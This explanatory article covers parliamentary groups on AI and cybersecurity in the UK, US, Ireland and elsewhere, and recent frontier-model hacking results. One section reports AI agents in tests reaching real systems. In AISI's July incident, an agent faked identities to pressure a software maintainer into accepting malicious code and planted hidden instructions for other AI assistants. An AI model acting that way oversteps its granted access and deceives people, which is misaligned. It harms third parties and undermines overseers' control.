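# Parliamentary working groups on AI and cybersecurity: how they are set up, what they can oversee, and what governments do with their advice

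## Why legislatures treat AI and cybersecurity together

Parliamentary working groups on AI and cybersecurity are groups of legislators, usually from several parties, who study how artificial intelligence affects the security of computer systems and advise their chamber, their party leaders or the government. Some are informal clubs open to any member, while others get a fixed task and a deadline from a committee or a whole chamber. The term "cross-party group" covers both kinds, but a working group in the strict sense has a set task and can advise but not make decisions. Such groups exist in the UK Parliament, the US Congress and the European Parliament, and Ireland's parliament has a full committee on AI.

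Governments had agencies responsible for cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data from intrusion, theft and disruption, long before most politicians took an interest in AI. The two subjects now overlap because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

### Legislatures, executives and oversight

A legislature makes law and approves taxes and public spending. The executive, meaning the government and its agencies, carries out the law and deals with AI risk day to day by testing models, warning companies and responding to attacks.

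In a parliamentary system such as the UK's, the party or coalition that commands a majority in the elected chamber forms the government, and its ministers sit in Parliament and answer questions there. Most of the members who could challenge a minister therefore belong to the minister's own side. Under the US Constitution, voters elect the president and Congress separately, and no member of Congress may hold executive office at the same time. Cabinet secretaries come to Congress only as witnesses. The European Union falls between the two systems. Its main executive body, the European Commission, needs the European Parliament's approval to take office, but commissioners are not members of the Parliament.

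Oversight is how a legislature finds out what the executive does and holds it to account. Members ask questions, hold hearings, request documents and publish reports. None of this requires a bill, so they can oversee subjects that no statute yet covers, including much of AI.

One British exchange shows the uses and limits of parliamentary questions. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026) records that on 21 April 2026 a member asked the technology secretary what assessment she had made of the country's preparedness for AI-enabled cyber threats. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied a week later. He listed an open letter to businesses, £90 million of new funding, a resilience pledge for companies to sign and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill then going through Parliament. He called the protection of critical infrastructure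 "robust" but cited no assessment. The reply was prompt and its list of policies was useful, but the member could not tell from it how well prepared the country was.

### Where the two subjects meet

AI and cybersecurity overlap in three ways. People use AI to attack and defend computer systems, and they also attack AI systems themselves. The third overlap involves AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a human directing each one. While being tested, these agents sometimes gain access to systems outside the test that belong to someone else.

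Attack and defence is the most familiar of these. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported intruders using agent software designed for authorised security testing. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said that the weaknesses were old ones, but that AI had made it faster and cheaper to exploit them at scale.

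Defenders use the same models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI, spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real ones. Which side gains more is still in dispute, and the evidence changed within a single autumn. In September David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were then issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still warning of a rise to come. He said that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand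 vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). The agency issued its "marked rise" statement three weeks later.

AI models are also targets. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A cheaper method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction", which condenses a long session so that a model can carry on working. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working that a model produces on the way to an answer, from one model to another. Townsend (2026) explained in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could make it cheaper to distil a rival system. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, but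 the finding is not evidence that a competitor has exploited it.

The third kind of case was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. According to Martin, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

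AISI, a government laboratory, had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traced this to an evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to attack other people's AI coding assistants by planting hidden instructions where they might read them. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

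AISI does not regard this as an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that keeps a test away from the institute's other systems. This matters in deciding who was at fault, because the agents used access the institute had granted rather than getting past a barrier. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it began on 25 July. The incident made AISI a subject for oversight, although it is also one of the few public bodies that can give legislators first-hand evidence about frontier models.

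### From April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before others found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the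 company was adding about 150 organisations.

Anthropic itself decided to restrict access. The company said it had been in discussions with US officials, but it chose the partners and set the terms. In October it replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals.

AISI checked the company's account by running Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial controls. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks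 once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete alone with a given reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and new models that spring exceeded even the faster pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

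AISI meanwhile spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

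The test conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly stresses, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary version could not count on the same result against a real company. But the April range had no active defenders either, so their absence does not explain the improvement. The NCSC took the result seriously enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

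The two announcements came less than eight months apart. A session of the UK Parliament, in which a bill normally has to pass, usually lasts about a year. A committee that began taking evidence on Mythos Preview in April and reported at Christmas would have described a model that could sometimes beat a weak network, when newer models were already beating a hardened network every time.

### Who holds the subject in government

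Responsibility for AI and cybersecurity is divided within government according to each agency's history. In Britain, the technology department leads on AI policy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within that department. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Foreign Secretary is accountable for GCHQ. The Security Minister, traditionally a Home Office post, shares the work and signed the open letter to businesses in April jointly with the technology secretary.

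Parliament's committees largely follow this division between departments. The House of Commons has a committee for each main department, so the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee follows the technology department and the Home Affairs Committee follows the Home Office. A separate Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, oversees GCHQ. The technology department's institute ran the December test, an arm of an intelligence agency reviewed the design and issued the public warning, and the organisations that have to act on the warning include hospitals, banks and power companies, each with its own ministry and committee. Each of these committees can claim responsibility for part of the matter, but none has a clear duty to examine all of it.

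In the United States, responsibility for AI and cybersecurity is split among more bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI and AISI work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The civilian cyber agency, however, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department. In the Senate, the Commerce, Homeland Security, Armed Services and Intelligence committees oversee these bodies.

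The result can look haphazard. In September 2026, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management was planning to investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three other senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill at the same time. The White House had outlined a voluntary AI security framework to a handful of technology companies without publishing the details, and more than two dozen advocates were asking it to release them.

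Legislatures can bring AI and cybersecurity together even when different committees cover them. Two committees can hold a joint inquiry, and the UK Parliament has a joint committee of both Houses on national security strategy, which looks across departments. Research staff can also cover both subjects together, as the UK Parliament's science office, POST, did in its June 2026 briefing *Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience*. A cross-party group has more freedom than committees or research staff because its members can define the subject and bring in colleagues from the technology, home affairs, defence and intelligence committees. However, ministers and companies may challenge the group's authority to question them.

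## The kinds of group and how each is set up

How seriously a minister or company has to take a cross-party group depends mostly on who set it up and on what terms. Its name is a poor guide because parliaments use "working group", "task force", "forum" and "committee" loosely. In 2025, for example, British ministers gave the title "Parliamentary Working Group" to a body that their own department ran. It is safer to judge a group by who creates it, who picks its members, how long it lasts, who staffs it, what it may demand, and who must respond to it.

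Most groups fall into four kinds. Members who share an interest form informal groups, and party leaders appoint task forces. A chamber or committee sets up a working group to do a particular job. A few parliaments have created a full committee for AI.

### Informal groups

Britain's all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are clubs of MPs and members of the House of Lords. They have no official status or powers, but they have detailed rules, which are in an annex to the House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). On 19 July 2023, a minister moved the motion to approve the rules with effect from 16 October, according to *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

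To register, a group needs at least 20 members and exactly four officers, including at least one officer from the governing party and one from the main opposition party. At least two officers must be MPs. The chair must also be an MP, although a peer can be co-chair. No MP may be an officer of more than six groups. Every MP and peer outside the government must be free to join. The group must hold two formal meetings a year, announce them a week ahead and keep minutes. Five members make a quorum.

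Registration lets the group call itself "parliamentary", use a version of Parliament's portcullis badge and book rooms on the estate, but gives it no right to summon anyone. The cover of each report the group publishes should carry a notice that neither House has approved the contents.

Stricter rules apply once a group receives outside benefits worth more than £1,500 in a calendar year. The Speaker nominates an MP from outside the group to chair its annual meeting, and the quorum rises to eight. The group must publish an annual report and a statement of its checks for foreign-government funding, and its four officers are jointly liable for compliance. No group, even one below the threshold, may accept a secretariat that a foreign government provides or pays for. The committee proposed these rules because it feared that companies were in effect buying access to legislators, and it warned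 that APPGs could become "the next great parliamentary scandal". Penalties can be light. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, the committee recommended in December 2025 that one MP apologise in writing for a single breach in a case about checks on foreign influence.

The APPG on AI dates from January 2017. Like all APPGs, it lapses at each general election and has to register again, which it has done after three elections. APPG reports also carry a cover notice disclaiming official authority. The group's brochure, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless calls it "the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on the subject, a description the rules do not support. The new rules have made it harder to set a group up, and in October 2024 charities were struggling with the process,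 according to PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024). A group on technology and national security has been less durable than the AI group. It last appeared on the register in November 2023 and was missing from the May 2026 edition (Parallel Parliament's *Technology and National Security APPG*).

The US Congress calls its informal groups caucuses. A caucus in the House of Representatives can register as a Congressional Member Organization, and the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* lists the steps. The founders write a letter giving the caucus's name, purpose, officers and a staff contact, and wait for the committee's approval. They have to repeat this in each two-year Congress. The steps set no minimum size and don't require members from both parties, so the founders decide whether a caucus is cross-party. The AI Safety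 and Innovation Caucus is a group of this kind.

Registration allows House members to use some of their office resources for the caucus's legislative work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators may join a House caucus, but the Senate keeps no register of its own.

A few caucuses qualify for more support. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organization Handbook* (2023), a caucus can seek "eligible" status if it registered in both the previous and the current Congress and had at least three House employees assigned to it in each. In the previous Congress, at least 30 members must also have spent part of their office allowance on shared staff for the caucus's work, and one member must take responsibility for its administration. Members can then transfer an aide and part of their budget to a caucus account, which can pay the aide's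 salary but not official travel or rented space, as PolicyRisk explains. A new AI caucus cannot meet the conditions for eligible status in its first Congress, so it has to rely on the time its members' own aides can spare.

The European Parliament's intergroups are similar. Members form them to exchange views informally, and each intergroup needs the backing of at least three of the Parliament's political groups. Intergroups must avoid any activity that outsiders could confuse with the Parliament's official work. Norway's Teknogruppa and South Korea's AI forum are also informal.

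Canada's Parliamentary Caucus on Emerging Technology connects legislators with experts, according to *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), an online tracker kept by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of national parliaments. The tracker also covers Estonia, where members form "support groups" around a shared interest. The Higher Education Support Group held a seminar on Estonian-language AI in February 2025 and another on AI in education in May 2026. Other Estonian groups, on the digital state, research and false information, cover AI as part of a wider subject. The tracker lists them all as working groups, but an open-ended club that runs seminars is closer to an all-party parliamentary group (APPG).

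### Task forces and working groups

Party leaders tend to create a task force when several committees claim jurisdiction over a subject, as the leaders of both parties in the US House did for AI in 2024. They choose the chairs and members, whose own offices usually supply much of the staff. Such a task force cannot compel a witness to appear. Its advantage over a caucus is that the leaders who commissioned its report also decide much of what the chamber votes on. If those leaders lose interest or lose their posts, no one else is clearly responsible for acting on the report.

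A working group inside a chamber or committee belongs to that parent body, which sets its task, supplies its staff, receives its findings and can adopt them as its own. The parent also keeps the formal powers, so if a company declines to answer the working group, the group has to ask the parent to act.

Morocco's parliament and the Dutch Senate have used working groups for AI, and legislators in the Philippines have used one for drafting. Committees in the Philippine Congress commonly ask a working group to combine overlapping bills into a single text. This is a narrower job than monitoring a law for years, which the European Parliament's group on the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI) has to do.

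Some commissions and subcommittees do much the same work as working groups. Colombia's Congress set up a Bicameral Ad Hoc Commission on Artificial Intelligence in October 2024 to review the AI bills before both chambers. In Israel, the Knesset's science and technology committee created a subcommittee on AI and advanced technologies in July 2023. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that government departments and central bank officials have given the subcommittee forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, and that the parliament's research centre has compared national AI strategies for it. A subcommittee is more permanent than a working group, since it can return to a subject without being given a new task each time.

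### Committees for AI alone

The fullest example of a committee devoted to AI is the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas. It has nine members from the lower house, the Dáil, and five from the upper house, the Seanad, drawn from across the political spectrum, as its first chair, Malcolm Byrne, wrote in *Any shifts in employment patterns as a result of AI* (2025).

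Sources give different dates for the creation of the Irish parliament's AI committee. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of a webinar at which the committee's deputy chair spoke, gives November 2024, while the same organisation's tracker gives May 2025. The Irish parliament's own papers show that the later date is nearly right. The Oireachtas' *Report of the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform* (2025) records that the motion to appoint the Dáil's new committees, and to join each with a Seanad counterpart, came before the Dáil on 30 April 2025. The list of committees for that motion, in Dáil Éireann's *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees*, includes the AI committee. In a debate a day earlier, a member referred to the committee as yet to be established (Oireachtas, 2025).

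The Dáil that created the AI committee was not elected until 29 November 2024, so the committee cannot date from that month. A row over speaking time then held up all the committees for months, as The Journal reported. The industry association Technology Ireland (2025) welcomed the AI committee on 25 April, five days before the motion, and already knew who would chair it. The members from both houses were probably in place in May.

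Most Irish parliamentary committees (17) follow a government department. Another four are "thematic" committees, on subjects such as EU affairs and the Good Friday Agreement, which each new Dáil has to set up again. The other two are "special" committees with a time limit, one on drug use and one on AI. The AI committee's remit covers the use and adoption of AI in every department, as well as improving understanding of the technology in parliament and among the public. Its initial term is two and a half years, which ends in autumn 2027 if counted from the April motion.

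The committee took evidence between June and November 2025 and published its first interim report on 16 December, with 85 recommendations. It wanted an immediate, coordinated approach across government, led by a national AI office, RTÉ reported. It also called for compulsory assessments of the effects of high-risk algorithms and more resources for the bodies that protect human rights. The committee asked to become permanent so that it could provide continuing oversight and guidance on AI policy and regulation, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025).

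James Geoghegan, the deputy chair, argued for a permanent committee at the Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar in May 2026. He said that a committee that cuts across departments gets what the webinar summary calls a "helicopter view" of AI in government, that its members build up expertise that would disperse after a short inquiry, and that scrutiny of AI has no natural end date. Ireland's approach to the EU AI Act strengthens his argument. The government has divided enforcement among 15 sector regulators, coordinated by a new AI Office, so a committee that follows one department would see only some of them.

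The committee had an interest in recommending its own survival. One drawback of keeping it is that a committee without a department has to find reasons for ministers to appear, whereas Irish departmental committees have a regular one because they also go through their department's bills and spending estimates. Permanence might not mean much by itself either, because even if the Dáil moved AI to the "thematic" list, the next Dáil could still decline to set the committee up again.

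In its second interim report, in June 2026, the committee made 39 recommendations and asked for the AI Office to sit outside any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). Two days later the committee had a new chair. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, had appointed Naoise Ó Cearúil, a member of his own party, according to Fianna Fáil's *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Irish parties share out committee chairs among themselves, so Martin was presumably acting as party leader, but the head of the government still chose who leads parliament's scrutiny of the government's use of AI.

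Malta's AI & Digital Parliamentary Committee has the lighter brief of studying developments in AI and the digital economy and reporting on them to parliament. *Q2 in 2026 Work Plan*, by the committee's chair, Ray Abela, proposes 19 meetings between December 2025 and June 2026, most of them briefings or hearings with public agencies, universities and industry bodies. The plan describes all the committee's products as "non-executive, reporting only", and any recommendations as non-binding. It also suggests a panel of outside experts, a quarterly report and a joint session with the health committee. Under this plan, the committee would learn a great deal about how Malta's agencies use AI, but could do little if an agency's answers were unsatisfactory.

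Other special committees have lasted for less time. In March 2024, Australia's Senate created one on adopting AI, which held six public hearings and reported that November. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies set one up in May 2025 that was expected to focus on a comprehensive AI bill from the Senate. A parliament can also leave the subject to an existing committee, as in South Africa, where the committee on communications and digital technologies has been scrutinising a national AI policy. The government published a draft in early 2026 and withdrew it after the public had commented, partly because readers noticed that AI had written some of it.

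### The four kinds compared

The table gives the usual answers to the six questions. Individual groups vary, especially in the last column, where each chamber writes its own terms.

| | Informal group | Leadership task force | Working group | AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who creates it** | Interested members | Party leaders | A chamber or a committee | One or both chambers, by formal decision |
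| **Who picks the members** | Members choose to join | Party leaders | The parent body, usually through the parties | The chamber, usually through the parties |
| **How long it lasts** | Until members stop registering it or an election intervenes | Until it reports or the leaders end it | Until it finishes its task | A fixed term, or the life of the parliament |
| **Who staffs it** | Members' own aides or an outside organisation | Mostly members' and leaders' offices | The parent body's staff | Parliament's staff |
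| **What it may demand** | Nothing | Nothing on its own authority | Nothing on its own; the parent may act for it | Whatever its terms allow, sometimes witnesses and papers |
| **Who must answer it** | Nobody | Nobody outside; the leaders receive its report | Nobody outside; the parent receives its report | In some parliaments, the government |
| **Examples** | UK APPGs, US caucuses, Estonian support groups | US House AI task force | Groups in Morocco, the Dutch Senate and the Philippines | Ireland, Malta |

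### Two hard cases

The UK's Parliamentary Working Group on AI and copyright does not belong in the table, although it had members from both Houses and several parties. It came out of a long dispute between the government and the House of Lords over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Peers wanted the bill to protect writers, musicians and artists whose work AI companies use to train models. On 6 June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the group in a letter to the chairs of Commons select committees, which scrutinise government. He promised "a cross-party effort" that would give Parliament a direct voice in his department and asked the committees to send representatives (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)).

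Four days later a minister, Chris Bryant, told the Commons that the government planned two working groups of people from the creative and technology industries, and "a separate group" of MPs and peers who took an interest in the subject (Hansard, 2025).

The committee chairs Meg Hillier, Caroline Dinenage and Chi Onwurah complained angrily that the invitations had gone to generic inboxes on the Friday evening, and that by Saturday morning a broadcast had already taken their acceptance for granted. Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025) quotes them as saying the proposal was unclear on "constitution and status, eligibility and protocols for participation". Two of their committees were already working together on AI and copyright, under that title. The chairs wanted to keep advising ministers separate from holding them to account. A group of legislators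 inside the department could blur the two, because a member who has helped to shape a policy in private may find it awkward to attack it in public.

Kyle apologised on 19 June for failing to consult them. In his reply, which Beyond the Vote also summarises, he said that he did not intend "a parliamentary group in the sense of being managed or resourced by parliament". He said his department would run it as a channel between ministers and the members who cared most about the issue, and that it would complement the committees' work. This was a reasonable aim, but the title implied a different kind of group. Under the APPG rules, an informal group of members must register to call itself "parliamentary". Bryant had chaired the committee that wrote those rules.

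The group then took months to set up. The industry experts first met on 16 July, while the parliamentary group was still only a commitment, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025). On 25 July another minister, Lord Vallance, said that any member of either House could express an interest in joining, but that the government would decide the membership, working with the committee chairs. His answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In mid-October a minister told MPs that the government was still setting the group up, according to Westminster Brief. By December there were two groups. Ministers had met MPs in October and peers in November, according to the UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* (2025).

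In March 2026 the government abandoned its preference for requiring copyright holders to reserve their rights if they wanted to keep their work out of AI training (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026)). It is hard to credit the parliamentarians' groups with much of this large change of policy, because the government had also received more than 11,500 responses to its consultation, held round tables with both industries and convened four groups of technical experts.

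In answer to the six questions, ministers created the body, decided its membership and provided its staff. It had no power to demand anything, and ministers did not have to reply to it. Ministers used it to consult legislators, and any report it produced would not have been a report from Parliament.

A working group run by a think tank does not count as a cross-party group here, even if staff from every party attend, because the think tank chooses the participants and publishes the results, and no elected member answers for them. The R Street Institute in Washington, for example, has run a working group on cybersecurity and AI with legislative staff among its advisers. Such a group is a source of advice to legislatures. It may know more about the subject than most caucuses do, and its advisers may take its ideas back to the members they work for.

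### How common they are, and how few cover both subjects

The Inter-Parliamentary Union had recorded parliamentary action on AI in 68 countries by 25 May 2026. Its record is the best available guide to how far parliamentary interest in AI has spread, and it includes proposals for dedicated bodies in very different kinds of parliament. Members in Argentina and Italy have introduced bills to create such bodies. In February 2025, the Australian parliament's public accounts committee recommended a parliamentary committee to oversee AI.

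The figure of 68, however, counts every country whose parliament has done something about AI, even if that was only a single seminar or an unpassed bill. Belgium's entry, for instance, consists of a proposed resolution and two bills. The total therefore does not show how many countries have a cross-party group, or how many of those groups meet regularly. The parliaments themselves supply the information, and they have little reason to report that a group has stopped meeting or that ministers ignored it. Entries can also be out of date. Canada's still describes a committee as discussing Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

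Few groups name both AI and cybersecurity. None of the dedicated AI bodies in Australia, Brazil, Colombia, Ireland and Israel has cybersecurity in its title. The Irish committee has organised its work around democracy, education, justice, public services and deepfakes. Malta's plan lists cybersecurity as a topic for two of its 19 meetings, one of which must also cover digital identity and electronic wallets.

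Westminster has separate all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) for AI and cybersecurity. The stated purpose of the APPG on cyber security and business resilience covers defence, fraud and critical infrastructure but does not mention AI. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Business Resilience APPG* listed three officers and 17 other members in December 2025. That meets the minimum of 20 members but is one officer short of the required four, perhaps because a post was vacant. A consultancy runs the group's secretariat. Parallel Parliament also lists a *Cyber Innovation APPG*.

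Ordinary committees have done more to connect the two subjects, mostly through work on crime. An Algerian committee held a seminar on AI and cybercrime in June 2025, and that August the Indian parliament's home affairs committee covered deepfakes in a report on cybercrime. Neither dealt with models that break into networks on their own. The Inter-Parliamentary Union webinar in May 2026 came closer to that problem. Its summary advises parliaments to talk to their national cybersecurity authorities and to include cybersecurity in their oversight of AI.

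## What cross-party membership achieves, and how it breaks down

The usual case for studying AI across party lines rests on four claims. Few legislators know enough about AI to write laws on it or to question the agencies that deal with it. A group with members from several parties can teach them together. Members who have learned the same facts will agree more easily on what to do, and whatever they agree on will last when another party takes control of the chamber. Each claim depends on the one before it. If members learn together and still disagree, the group has usefully educated them but is unlikely to produce laws.

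The US Congress is a good place to test these claims because its members have tried four kinds of group since 2023: a small Senate working group, a bipartisan House task force, a single-party commission and, most recently, a caucus.

Few people dispute the claim about knowledge. Members must take positions on far more subjects than they have time to study, so they rely on colleagues and interest groups. There are exceptions, such as Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was a graduate student in machine learning when he joined the House task force, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. But in December 2025 Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, still said that policymakers in Congress "need to educate themselves" about AI (*Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, published by her office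 in 2025).

Members still wrote many AI bills despite their lack of knowledge. TechNet (2024), an association of technology companies, had counted more than 150 in the 2023–2024 Congress by October 2024. A shared group might have improved those bills.

### Whether information crosses party lines

Political scientists call caucuses, all-party groups and intergroups "legislative member organizations". In the main study of them, *Bridging the Information Gap*, Ringe, Victor and Carman (2013) compare such groups across several democracies and look closely at the US Congress and the European Parliament. They argue that these groups matter because they have no fixed role in passing laws. Members join out of interest, get to know colleagues from other parties and committees, and exchange information about policy, some of which they could not get elsewhere. The evidence comes from network analysis,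 statistics and many interviews.

In an earlier network analysis, *The Social Utility of Informal Institutions*, Victor and Ringe (2009) used the caucus memberships that House members reported to a congressional directory in 2007, keeping the 452 caucuses with at least two members. They counted two members as linked if they shared at least one caucus. This linked 93 per cent of all possible pairs, and 48 per cent of the links were between members of different parties. Because the parties were close to equal in size, about 50 per cent of links would have been between parties if members had ignored party.

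This is weaker evidence that caucuses bring the parties together than it appears. House members join dozens of caucuses, and two members of the same caucus count as linked even if neither has ever been to a meeting. The data show who could have exchanged information, and only the interviews in the later book provide much evidence of who did.

Victor and Ringe also used a finer measure, "maximum flow", which reflects how many different routes through other members connect a pair. The average pair scored about 2,027. Members of the same party were a little better connected (2,079) than members of different parties (1,975). Seniority made a much larger difference, with pairs in which both members had served longer than average scoring 2,526. Pairs that included someone who had won the last election with 55 per cent of the vote or less scored only 1,314. Pairs that included a party or committee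 leader scored higher than pairs without one.

Victor and Ringe concluded that the caucus system "helps the powerful retain power", whereas earlier scholars had thought caucuses helped junior members make up for their lack of position. An AI caucus of newcomers can therefore expect less from the network than one that includes committee leaders, however much its members know about AI.

Victor and Ringe expected members who shared a committee to be better connected through caucuses than members who did not, but found them slightly less connected. The difference was small, but it suggests that caucuses do more than bring together members who already meet in committee. That would help groups on AI and cybersecurity, whose subject is spread over many committees.

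*Are networked legislators better at their jobs?* (2020) found that, between 1993 and 2016, members near the centre of the House caucus network were more effective lawmakers. Their connections may have made them more effective, or colleagues may have sought them out because they were already effective. Victor, Haptonstahl and Ringe (2013) expected party conflict to drive members into bipartisan caucuses, since members of a polarised chamber have few other chances to meet the other side. If they are right, more bipartisan AI caucuses may be a sign that ordinary cooperation is getting harder.

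### The Senate working group and the House task force

The Senate acted first, in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, formed an AI working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That autumn they held nine forums, closed to the press and public, at which senators heard from company heads, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 the four published a "roadmap" of policies and left the committees to turn it into bills. Closing the forums may have made discussion franker, but it also kept outsiders from checking what the companies had told senators.

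The House group was larger. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each named 12 members to a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Its job was to write a report in consultation with the committees that had jurisdiction. It could not amend a bill or send one to the House floor, so the committees kept all their power.

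The task force was an effective way to teach members together. Its 24 members sat on 20 House committees between them and heard from more than 100 experts in companies, universities, government and civil society, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). Their report, delivered on 17 December 2024, ran to more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), a summary for computing researchers, found it similar to the Senate roadmap.

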